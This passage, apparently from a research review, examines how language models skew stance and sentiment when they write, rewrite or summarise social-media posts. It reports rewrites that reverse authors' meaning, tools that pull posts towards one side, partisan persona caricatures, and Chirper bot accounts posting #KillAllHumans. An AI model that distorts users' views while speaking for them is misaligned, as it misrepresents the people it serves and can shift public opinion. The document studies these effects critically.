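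Opponents don't attack a candidate every time they post, so the expected rate of dissent is lower than 22.3%. Most of the real comments that GPT-4 replaced were neutral about the candidate. If GPT-4 had made the real opponents object as often as the invented ones, which was at most 30% of the time, opposition would have been at most 6.7% (0.3 × 22.3%) in Trump's forum and 3.3% in Clinton's. Dissent still fell short of what the histories implied, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

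The labels are also a weak point, because GPT-4 judged its own comments and the only example in its labelling prompt was a crude insult to the candidate. It may have recognised blunt opposition in the human histories but labelled its own polite objections neutral, which would exaggerate the loss of dissent. The invented anti-Trump comment also complains about his "entire time in office", which hadn't started in 2016, so GPT-4 had to continue threads in which its character made no sense.

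GPT-4 avoided dissent in both forums, so a simple preference for one party can't explain the results. One explanation is that it agreed with the forum. Another is that it may avoid criticising named politicians anywhere, which is what dissent required in both forums. The slant of the individual post had little effect on the slant of GPT-4's comment, which is surprising if the model was simply agreeing with what it had just read. A forum devoted to opposing a candidate would separate the two explanations, because dissent there would mean praising the candidate.

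Models don't always side with most commenters. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares models' advice with the top human comments on posts asking for advice, including some about abuse and infidelity. The more the human commenters agreed that the poster should leave, the further the models' advice was from theirs. The gap was 0.17 on posts where at least half of the comments favoured leaving, and 0.34 where at least 80% did. These models were advising the poster rather than imitating a commenter, so the result doesn't contradict the Reddit experiment.

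### Edits that lean one way

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested the kind of help that platform writing tools offer. They told nine models to improve tweets on six topics and turn one-sentence arguments on eight topics into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. They ran each text five times with each of three prompts, such as "Make the following post more engaging". LinkedIn's "Enhance post" button offered similar help until the company discontinued it in 2026.

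To score stance, the researchers used five embedding models in the way described earlier, with *a* and *b* as the average embeddings of human texts for and against the topic. Each classifier then converted the two similarities into a confidence between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour):

*p* = exp(cos(*x*, *a*)/*T*) / [exp(cos(*x*, *a*)/*T*) + exp(cos(*x*, *b*)/*T*)].

The constant *T* controls how strongly the difference between a comment's two similarities affects the confidence *p*. If the similarities are 0.62 and 0.55 and *T* is 0.05, then *p* is 0.80. The final score averages the five confidences, giving more weight to the classifiers that were more accurate on a small set of held-out texts. The combined classifier identified the correct side for 87% of the human tweets and 90% of the human arguments. Its lowest accuracy was 82%, on tweets about feminism.

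The shift β is the stance drift defined earlier, the rewrite's score *y* minus the original's score *x*. One tweet, tagged #feminist, said that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made its author ugly. It scored 0.704, and Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it as a proud declaration that scored 0.965, so β was +0.261. The score measures how confidently the classifiers place a text on one side, so a rise can mean that the view is expressed more clearly rather than more strongly.

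A regression for each model and topic helps with this problem. It is the random-effects model described earlier, with an added term for the side the author took:

β = *a* + *b* × (original side) + text effect + prompt effect + remainder,

where *a* and *b* are now ordinary coefficients. With the two sides coded as −½ and +½, *a* is the average shift over both. If a tool moves supportive posts by +0.05 and opposed ones by +0.15, *a* is +0.10. If it only makes everyone clearer, moving supportive posts by +0.10 and opposed ones by −0.10, *a* is zero. A non-zero *a* therefore indicates a pull in one direction.

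Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts towards one side on all six tweet topics, in favour of feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Clinton and Trump, and against atheism. The other models were broadly similar, although some of their shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The shifts weren't simply towards the left, since they favoured Trump as well as Clinton.

These estimates cover only rewrites that stayed on the author's side, on the assumption that few people would publish a post that contradicted their views. The table below shows the rewrites that changed sides for Gemma and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the experiment. The gun control and death penalty rows come from the drafting task, and the rest come from the tweets.

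| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
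| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Luna's comments changed sides much less often, but usually in the same direction. The exception was atheism, where most of the few changes went the other way.

Some of these rewrites reversed the author's meaning. A tweet that mocked worries about melting ice with "SO ALARMING" and the hashtag #climatechangehoax became an earnest warning with #ClimateAction. Another tweet asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. Qwen3 32B's version began "Are we ready to embrace the power of experience?"

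Cheerful wording could account for part of the measured shift in stance, though. People who support a candidate or a movement often write about it enthusiastically, so an embedding classifier may score an enthusiastic rewrite as supportive even if the opinion hasn't changed. Many of the tweets labelled "against atheism" are religious, so the same uplifting tone would be scored as opposition to atheism. This would explain why measured support rises for both Clinton and Trump but falls for atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that telling Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views moved its scores in the expected directions, so the score does respond to stance, but it could also respond to cheerfulness. The study has no hand-labelled rewrites, and a few hundred would settle whether tone explains part of the shift.

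The researchers also compared each model's edits with its own stated opinions. They asked each model for a statement beginning "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and scored it with the same classifiers. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinion and average shift was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in the shifts. The models' statements favoured atheism, for example, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. A model's stated opinion is therefore a poor predictor of how it will change other people's posts.

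Models can also favour a particular side on a given topic when they have no human draft to edit. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), groups of models that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the groups drifted towards support.

### One line in Grok's instructions

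Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined X's "Explain this post" button, which shows readers background from Grok beside a post without changing the post itself. X publishes the button's prompt, so the researchers could run it themselves through Grok's API, with web search and X search turned on.

In one study, Grok explained 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, all from different accounts and still online. It explained each post five times, using three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 labelled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the author's side and 4% opposed it.

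Two differences summarise the asymmetry:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post).

After allowing for repeated explanations of the same post, Grok's support bias was 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38) and its opposition bias was 0.04 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). Both would be zero if Grok treated the two sides alike. The interval for support is wide because all the claims behind it come from only 78 posts.

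The researchers then removed the prompt's four guidelines for Grok one at a time. The third was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Including it raised the support bias by 0.20 and the opposition bias by 0.05. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. No other guideline significantly increased both biases.

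This is stronger evidence of a cause than most studies of bias provide, because the researchers changed one line and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. However, the audit covers only one subject, and the posts date from 2016. Facts can also be labelled as support for one side. One of the pro-choice examples in GPT-5.4's instructions is a statistic comparing the risks of abortion and childbirth, so an accurate claim can still contribute to the bias. The audit does establish that the direction of a slant isn't a fixed property of language models. Other models' edits made tweets more favourable to abortion, while X's instructions made Grok's explanations less favourable to it.

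### Mild opinions that come back strong

A generated comment can take the right side and still misrepresent the person it imitates, for example by making someone who would quite like a bike lane sound like a campaigner. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, measured this with 112 propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". They gave a model a proposition and one of five positions, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and had it write an argument of up to 100 words. In a separate call, they gave the same model only the proposition and the argument, and had it choose the position the argument expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each position on each proposition.

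The results form a five-by-five transition matrix from the positions given to the writer to those the reader chose. Liu and colleagues average the five diagonal cells to get the stance preservation rate, which would be 1 if the reader always chose the position the writer was given and 0.2 if it guessed at random. Their "stance drift" therefore includes any shift between the intended position and a model's reading of it, not only a shift between a draft and its rewrite.

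The table shows GPT-5.4's results with the default prompts and with the study's best configuration, in which the model reasoned more before answering and reviewed its work as if it were an impartial third party.

| Position given to the writer | Same position, default | Stronger position on the same side, default | Same position, best | Stronger position on the same side, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
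| Agree strongly | 99.6% | – | 96.1% | – |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 72.2% | 26.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | – | 60.7% | – |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | – | 91.8% | – |
| Average of the five | 59.3% | | 77.5% | |

The default score of 0.593 is low almost entirely because GPT-5.4 usually classified the two moderate positions as strong ones. It rarely mistook one side for the other. If only the side matters, so that "Agree" and "Agree strongly" count as the same answer, the default score rises to 0.923. The best configuration improved on the default by preserving the strength of opinions better. It scores slightly lower when only the side matters, at 0.912, because it turned neutral arguments into partisan ones more often.

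The average also treats the five positions as equally common, which they rarely are. Suppose 30% of a forum's members agree with a proposition, 30% disagree, 20% are neutral and 10% hold each strong position. At GPT-5.4's default rates, the generated comments would preserve the positions of only 42% of members. In a polarised forum, with 30% at each extreme, 10% in each moderate group and 20% neutral, they would preserve 76%, so the same model looks far more faithful when more of the people it imitates hold strong opinions.

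None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the default prompts. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.686, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored lower until it was given more time to reason. The largest problem also varied by model. For GPT-3.5-turbo and a small Gemma model, it was comments that took the opposite side from the person being imitated.

A perfect score may be impossible for any writer, because 100 words and an instruction not to name the position leave few ways to distinguish "Agree" from "Agree strongly". Liu and colleagues didn't test human writers, but they did have nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about one proposition, "The use of AI should be abandoned". For each of the 20 arguments meant to mildly oppose abandoning AI, most of the readers recognised mild opposition, but GPT-5.4 misread it as strong opposition.

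The 20 arguments that were meant to mildly support abandoning AI went wrong when GPT-5.4 wrote them. Most human readers took every one of them as opposing the idea, because they said things like "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully". Some of the drift therefore occurs when the text is written and some when it is judged, so a study of generated comments that uses an LLM judge can wrongly rate moderate comments as extreme. The rates for this one proposition don't generalise to others, and it may be unusual because it asks a model to argue against AI.

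### Telling the effects apart

The three experiments show different effects, which a single average can't distinguish. For example, four people's support for a bike lane might be 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows invented positions that a model might express on their behalf.

| Effect | Expressed positions | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a supportive thread | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | +0.175 |
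| Agreement with a hostile thread | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.175 |
| Pull in favour of bike lanes | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 | +0.10 |
| Loss of moderate positions | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |

Putting the same imitated people in a thread that takes the other side would reverse a shift caused by agreement with the thread, but not one caused by the topic. When generated comments lose the moderate positions, they move further apart but their average stays the same, so researchers can detect the loss only by looking at each position separately.

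The effects can also oppose each other. In a supportive thread, agreement would soften a mild opponent's comment, while the loss of moderate positions would harden it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. GPT-4 was free to stay neutral in Cirulli and colleagues' threads, and often did, whereas Liu and colleagues' prompt required an argument. No study here measures all three effects in one model, so their relative sizes are unknown. Measuring them together would require the same users, threads on both sides and several topics.

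### Personas that turn into caricatures

Giving a model more information about a person can make its imitation of them too partisan. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models answer tweets in place of 1,186 real X users during the 2024 US election. One version gave the model only a number for the user's political leaning, while the other gave it the user's names, biography and 30 past tweets.

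DeepSeek wrote pro-Republican replies for about 45% of the Republican users' tweets when given only the number, and for 95% when given the tweets. For users whose own posts were mostly neutral or balanced, its share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The larger Gemini model was an exception and kept a sizeable share of neutral replies.

The 95% rate is a poor imitation of users who are only mildly partisan. The study counts users as Republican if their average leaning is above 0.25, where a pro-Republican tweet scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a pro-Democratic one −1. Someone whose tweets are 30% pro-Republican and 70% neutral qualifies, with a leaning of 0.3. A model that makes this person partisan 95% of the time matches their side but greatly exaggerates how often they take it. It also erases differences within the group, because members who vary in how often they talk politics all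 do so constantly in the generated comments.

The models also exaggerated users' style. About 13% of the human tweets contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, while Mistral's replies used them in over 49% of cases. Some hashtags, such as #MAGA, were 10 to 15 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in human ones. Perspective scored about 5% of the human replies above 0.6 for toxicity, and Google's models exceeded that rate when they had seen the users' tweets. The contrast with paraphrases, which became less hostile, suggests that examples of a user's rudeness can overcome a model's usual politeness. Overall, the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

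Earlier research had found a similar problem in personas built from surveys. Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' average answers resembled those in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large US survey, but answers within subgroups were too partisan. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos traced the exaggeration to particular sentences in the persona.

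Researchers turned respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES) survey into personas with lines such as "You are a strong Democrat" and "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020". The survey asks people to rate parties and public figures from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Anything rated 90 or more went on a list of things the persona loves, and anything rated 10 or less on a list of things it hates. The models then rated the two parties as these personas. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points larger than the real respondents' gap. Deleting the love and hate lists brought the gap back to the respondents' level. Deleting the party label and the vote as well made it smaller than the respondents' gap.

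Part of the exaggeration therefore comes from how researchers turn survey answers into personas. Someone who rates a politician 10 out of 100 in a survey may hardly think about that politician otherwise. But every prompt includes the words "You hate" and the politician's name, which gives the model a cue to express that hatred every time. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that this is why the personas are so partisan, though they don't test it directly. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" didn't make the comments less political. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, but three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, gave consistent results.

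Partisan personas also affect how models react to other people's posts. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models with a neutral persona endorsed few messages that used persuasion techniques. Partisan personas made endorsement more polarised, and this effect was clearer for social-media posts than for news.

### Sentiment towards "us" and "them"

Comments also take sides by praising the writer's own group or disparaging another. Most of the large-scale evidence is now dated. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". They labelled the completions with a RoBERTa sentiment classifier and found similar trends when they repeated the analysis with VADER.

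In model-generated text, the odds of being positive were 93% higher for "We are" sentences than for "They are" sentences, and the odds of being negative were 115% higher for "They are" sentences. If 40% of the "They are" sentences were positive, for example, their odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 93% gives 1.29, which means 56% of the "We are" sentences would be positive. In human text from the web, the corresponding increases in odds were 68% and 69%, and most of the individual models were statistically indistinguishable from that human average.

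The method measures the sentiment of a sentence, not an attitude to any particular group. For example, one model completed "We are" with an apology for an inconvenience, which counted as a negative statement about its own side. The results still changed sharply after further training on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. The increase in odds rose from 86% to 361% for positive "We are" sentences, and from 82% to 550% for negative "They are" sentences. Instruction-tuned models were less hostile towards "them" than comparable base models.

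That milder default disappears when a model is given a partisan persona. Michailidis and colleagues asked their personas whether members of each party were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean, and allowed "don't know" as an answer. With the full persona, the models gave nearly every good trait to the persona's own party and nearly every bad one to the other party. Every Democratic persona called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican personas said the same of Democrats. Deleting the love and hate lists, which had corrected the party ratings, made no difference to the trait answers. The gap shrank only when the researchers also removed the sentence naming the persona's party. ANES has no comparable questions about traits, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown, but real partisans are unlikely to be unanimous.

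## Does the shift grow when models rewrite or answer one another?

The shift can grow, but when models rewrite a text repeatedly, it tends to level off. A small shift could build up in three ways. Models may rewrite text that has already been rewritten by a model. Accounts run by models may answer one another, so that each reply influences the tone of the next. Or people may read posts that a model has edited, change their minds slightly, and write new posts for the model to edit. Experiments have tracked repeated rewriting step by step. Most of the evidence on conversations is averaged over whole chats or communities, and the argument that the shift grows among people relies mainly on a mathematical model.

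### Rewriting a rewrite

Since 1932, psychologists have run transmission chains, which are written versions of the telephone game, where each player passes a message to the next. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) adapted the method to an early version of ChatGPT, using material from studies of people. The model favoured the same kinds of content as people do, including negative and threatening content.

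This can be consistent with the finding that models make text more positive or neutral, because the content that a retelling keeps is different from its tone. For example, if a post describes a cycling accident and a sunny picnic, a model could drop the picnic and report the accident in calm words. The negative content would remain, but the sentiment would move towards neutral.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured tone directly in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave 20 human texts to six models, the newest of which was GPT-4o mini, and ran each text through 50 steps, five times per model. At each step, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They scored each version for toxicity with a classifier and for sentiment with VADER.

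Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Sentiment changed little when the models rephrased text, but changed more when they had more freedom. This fits the earlier evidence that paraphrasing reliably removes abuse but doesn't necessarily make a text more positive.

The result after one step often predicted later results poorly. When the models wrote texts inspired by the ones they were given, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than those of Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. A developer who tested only one rewrite would have chosen the more toxic model for a long chain.

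### Where the drift stops

The earlier formula for a rewrite, *s*′ = *a* + *b* × *s*, also explains how drift can stop. Applying it repeatedly to the same two drafts, again with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.6, gives these scores:

| Number of rewrites | Angry draft | Cheerful draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| 1 | −0.26 | +0.46 |
| 2 | −0.06 | +0.38 |
| 3 | +0.07 | +0.33 |
| 5 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
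| 10 | +0.24 | +0.25 |

The scores of both drafts approach +0.25, the fixed point *a* / (1 − *b*), at which a rewrite no longer changes the score. Each rewrite removes 40% of the remaining distance, so the first changes the score most. The total drift is 1 / (1 − *b*) times the change from the first rewrite, or 2.5 times here. The score would keep rising by 0.1 per rewrite until it reached the end of the scale only if *b* were 1.

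Perez and colleagues fitted a line like this to whole chains, predicting the score after 50 steps from the score of the original text. The slope was between −1 and 1 for every model, task and property, which implies a fixed point. They call this point an attractor and define its strength as one minus the slope. At a strength of 1, the final score doesn't depend on the original text. Attractors were strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The fixed point for sentiment was also more positive in the two tasks that gave the models more freedom than rephrasing. Writing a reply is closer to these tasks than to rephrasing, so a thread of generated comments may lose its original sentiment faster than a repeatedly edited post.

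A slope below 1 is weak evidence by itself, because VADER scores are limited to between −1 and +1. A text that starts near +1 has hardly any room to rise, so even random changes would lower the slope. A single fixed point can also misrepresent the results. The Llama 3 chains ended in two groups with different sentiment. If half the texts finished at +0.9 and half at −0.9, a fitted line might put the fixed point near zero, even though no text ended there.

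Text length also affects VADER scores. A sentence whose only word in VADER's lexicon is "good" scores 0.44, while a text with five such sentences scores 0.93. GPT-4o mini and Mixtral tended to make texts longer, so some of their scores may have become more extreme without any change in the sentiment of individual sentences.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Drift No More?*, that drift levelled off. At each turn, they measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token differed from GPT-4.1's, rather than measuring sentiment. In one test, they asked models to write in a formal style and then, over eight turns, gave increasingly contradictory instructions, such as adding personal anecdotes. In another, simulated customers talked to a service agent. The difference fluctuated around a roughly constant level, and reminding the model of its goal usually lowered that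 level.

To estimate the level, Dongre and colleagues checked whether a large difference at one turn tended to shrink at the next. It did, but noise alone can produce this pattern, since an unusually high measurement is likely to be followed by a lower one. About ten turns may also be too few to reveal a slow upward trend. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against rapid growth than for a permanent limit.

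### Chats among models

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, put eight models in simulated chatrooms. In the main experiment's 4,000 conversations, groups of two to eight participants, each with a different social role, took turns writing two or three sentences about topics such as government surveillance. The researchers scored every message with VADER and compared the results with two collections of chats between paid volunteers.

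The simulated chats were more positive than the human ones, except that OpenAI's o3 showed no detectable difference from one of the two human collections. Both o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which are reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, were less positive than the other six models. The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did. Although their chats were generally more positive, the models used fewer emotional words overall.

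The size of the gap is hard to interpret. Extra length can raise VADER scores here too, so the models would look more positive if the human messages were shorter. The choice of human chats for comparison could instead have narrowed the gap. Most of the simulated chats were about debate topics, whereas the volunteers were getting to know each other or discussing general-interest subjects, and real debates would probably have been less friendly.

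Bian and colleagues suggest that the participants reinforce one another's optimism, but an average over whole chats can't test this. A chat in which every message scores 0.6 has the same average as one in which the scores rise steadily from 0.3 to 0.9, and only the rising scores fit a reinforcing cycle. Each model may have written cheerfully from its first message on.

Their evidence from larger groups is also inconclusive. With Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment rose as groups grew from five participants to 32, but the maximum chat length also rose, from 30 messages to 150. The increase could therefore come from longer chats, larger groups or both. A better test would keep the group size fixed, plot sentiment by turn, and hide everyone else's messages from some participants. If those participants' messages became just as positive, reading the others' messages couldn't have caused their shift.

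The chats did become more repetitive. Over the first 30 turns, later messages were more similar to one another than earlier ones were, and topics from the opening messages lasted longer than in human chats. These measurements show a cumulative change in content, but they don't show one in mood.

*Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs* (Qiang, 2025) measured sentiment separately in each round of replies. In the first round, a language model instructed to stay neutral wrote 31 replies to a neutral post. A classifier labelled 26 of them positive and five neutral. When the model then answered those replies, almost every answer was positive.

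The share of positive comments can grow with each round even if the model's tendency to reply positively stays the same. If 84% of replies to neutral posts are positive, and all replies to positive posts are positive, a chain that starts with a neutral post has a neutral share of 16% after the first round, 2.6% after the second and 0.4% after the third. Most of the change happens in the first round, and it ends when no neutral posts remain. The reported result is also based on only one starting post, and a classifier may label a merely polite reply as positive.

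In the same study, however, replies in 100 simulated chains of four users mostly kept the tone of the opening post, while discussions on Reddit's world news forum often changed tone. Qiang thinks the prompts, which specified an emotion, probably kept the simulated tone constant. Each simulated user posted only once, so the design also left out the back-and-forth in which a real argument can escalate.

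### Communities that turn hostile or partisan

Communities run by models don't always become cheerful. The Chirper study, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, covers seven million posts by 32,000 accounts between April 2023 and May 2024. Of these accounts, 31% published at least one post that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The accounts often posted about humans, some using the hashtag #KillAllHumans and others #SaveHumanity.

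The 31% figure counts accounts that published at least one toxic post, so it may make toxic posts seem more common than they were. The accounts averaged about 219 posts each. If toxic posts were spread evenly, about one in 600 posts being toxic would be enough for 31% of accounts to publish at least one. Some accounts published many more than others, so the true rate could be higher. Posts about humans contained 25.5% less joy and 5% more anger than posts in general, but also 12.5% more optimism, so the mood was mixed.

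Some evidence suggests that the accounts influenced one another. Their posts gradually became less like their backstories, the prompts that defined their personalities. The similarity between accounts linked by a follow also rose about sixfold over a year, even among accounts that never had a backstory. Adding information about an account's neighbours improved predictions of its stance on humans, but only from an F1 score of 80% to 83%.

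The study is descriptive and makes no causal claim. Linked accounts could have become more alike because the whole platform did, so they should be compared with unlinked accounts over the same period. Growing similarity also doesn't imply growing hostility, since friendly accounts can converge too. The 31% figure covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether hostility rose.

Chirper's accounts were more politically polarised than those on human networks, but they separated less into camps. Chirper scored 0.78 on an index of polarisation, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for human networks. Its assortativity, which would be 1 if accounts followed only their own side and 0 if they ignored sides, was 0.13, compared with 0.58 for people.

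A community can also become more partisan through what its members see, even if no account changes what it writes. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, all run by GPT-4o mini, who could post, repost and follow one another. Only about 8% of follows crossed party lines. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers and reposts, which would give their posts a larger share of readers' attention.

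That advantage was small. The correlation between partisanship and followers averaged 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts, and in one of the five runs the correlation was 0.01. The separation into parties was much stronger, but the prompts may have exaggerated it. The simulated users came from the same American election survey as the personas described earlier that turned into partisan caricatures. Larooij and Törnberg also measured follows and attention rather than sentiment, so their simulation can't show whether the posts became angrier.

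### From edited posts to changed opinions

When people use a writing tool, their next post starts from their own opinion rather than from the last rewrite. Drift can still accumulate if the edited posts change readers' opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who had found that models pull posts towards one side when improving them, built a mathematical model of this process. It extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model from 1990, in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions of those around them:

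*x*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = λ<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>(0) + (1 − λ<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>j</sub> *W*<sub>ij</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>(*t*)).

The terms are:

- *x*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion in round *t*, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and *x*<sub>i</sub>(0) is the opinion they started with.
- λ<sub>i</sub> is their stubbornness, the weight they give to that original opinion.
- *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of person *i*'s attention that goes to person *j*. Each person's shares add up to 1.
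- *f* is what the writing tool does to an opinion. If *j* holds the opinion *x*<sub>j</sub>, readers see *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) in the edited post.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a proposed bike lane and has a stubbornness of 0.2. The tool turns an opinion *x* into *f*(*x*) = 0.9*x* + 0.08, so a post that should express 0.5 expresses 0.53. Everyone holds the same opinion, so it doesn't matter who reads whom, and the equation becomes

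new opinion = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.08) = 0.164 + 0.72*x*.

| Round | Opinion people hold | Opinion in their edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.569 | 0.592 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.604 |
| Long run | 0.586 | 0.607 |

The held opinion settles at 0.164 / 0.28, or about 0.586. The tool moves a single post by 0.03 but eventually moves opinion by 0.086, nearly three times as much. Like repeated rewriting, the process has a fixed point because each round passes on only part of the previous change.

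If the tool has the form *f*(*x*) = *a* + *b* × *x* and everyone is equally stubborn, the long-run shift in average opinion is the average shift from a single edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *b*)].

This also holds for groups with mixed opinions, provided that everyone receives as much total attention as they give. In the example, the factor is 0.8 / 0.28, or 2.86. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the factor would be 0.91 and opinion would settle at only 0.527. The network amplifies this tool's bias only if stubbornness is below about 0.47. Even with stubbornness near zero, opinion wouldn't go past 0.8, the tool's fixed point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the tool to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone and whose opinion is always 0.8.

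They also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. The users' opinions were invented, but the effect of editing came from posts that Gemma 3 12B had rewritten. With 60% of users relying on the tool, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average shift from one edit. This ratio can be large even when both shifts are small. For example, an initial shift of 0.01 multiplied by 8.9 is only 0.089.

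The simulation assumes that people treat an edited post as its author's sincere opinion and shift their own opinions towards it. Real readers may discount posts that sound machine-written, and authors may undo edits that misrepresent them. The estimated effect of editing may also include changes in tone that the classifiers mistook for changes in stance, and these might not affect readers' opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users, which would be needed to measure how much opinions actually shift.

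The shift also depends on the share of posts that the tool edits. If it edits only 5% of the posts people see in the bike-lane example, opinion settles at about 0.506 instead of 0.586. At 42%, the share of LinkedIn posts that GPTZero flagged as AI-generated, opinion would settle at 0.543, assuming the tool had edited all of those posts and shifted them the same way.

### Positive summaries on Weibo

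A study of the Chinese platform Weibo is a rare test of whether biased AI text changes what people write afterwards. Weibo's model summarises a sample of users' posts under a trending hashtag. In *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared the sentiment of the summaries, the sampled posts and all the posts for 2,421 hashtags from November 2024. They used a classifier whose scores usually fall between −2 and +2.

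| Text | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 |
| Posts that the model sampled | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 1.04 |

The summaries were 0.65 points more positive than the posts they were supposed to represent. Choosing posts added 0.06 points, and writing the summary added 0.59. Liu and Zhang noticed that the model tended to choose posts by influential users and official accounts, which may explain the 0.06-point shift. They also point to the Chinese government's promotion of "positive energy" online, so the size of the bias may differ in other countries. The classifier could also make different errors on polished summaries than on ordinary posts.

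Weibo had introduced the summaries for only some hashtags, which let Liu and Zhang test whether the summaries affected later posts. They calculated how much sentiment changed after each hashtag last appeared on the trending list, then compared the change for hashtags with and without a summary. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any constant difference between the two groups, but it assumes that sentiment in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the summaries.

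Hashtags with positive summaries changed by 0.041 points less than those without summaries (standard error 0.041, 95% interval about −0.12 to +0.04). For negative summaries, the difference was +0.013 (95% interval about −0.10 to +0.13). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. An increase of more than 0.04 points after positive summaries is unlikely, and 0.04 is small compared with the 0.65 points by which summaries exaggerated the mood.

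However, the study measured the effect of making a summary available, whether or not users read it. Users had to scroll down to a folded summary and click on it to see the full text. If 1% of the people who later posted had read a summary, and it had made their posts one point more positive, the average would have risen by only 0.01, far too little for the study to detect. The comparison also covered only the three days after a hashtag last appeared on the list, while the opinion model assumes repeated exposure over many rounds.

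The Weibo result is therefore consistent with the opinion model, which predicts little change when people see few altered texts. It also shows that a strong bias in AI text can have no visible effect on a platform, even when the text is available for thousands of popular topics. By May 2025, Weibo had given the summaries their own tab on its website, so the same experiment might now reach many more readers.

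## What causes the skews, and what reduces them?

The best-supported cause of the shift towards neutral text is preference training, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate well. When researchers compare the same model's writing before and after this training, the later text is less varied and usually less emotional. Changing the prompt also has a proven effect. The evidence on safety training is weaker because it comes mostly from comparisons of finished models, which differ in many other ways. Giving a model examples of a person's real comments reduces the skews more than describing the person does.

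### From base model to assistant

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy example answers. Preference training comes next, and some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

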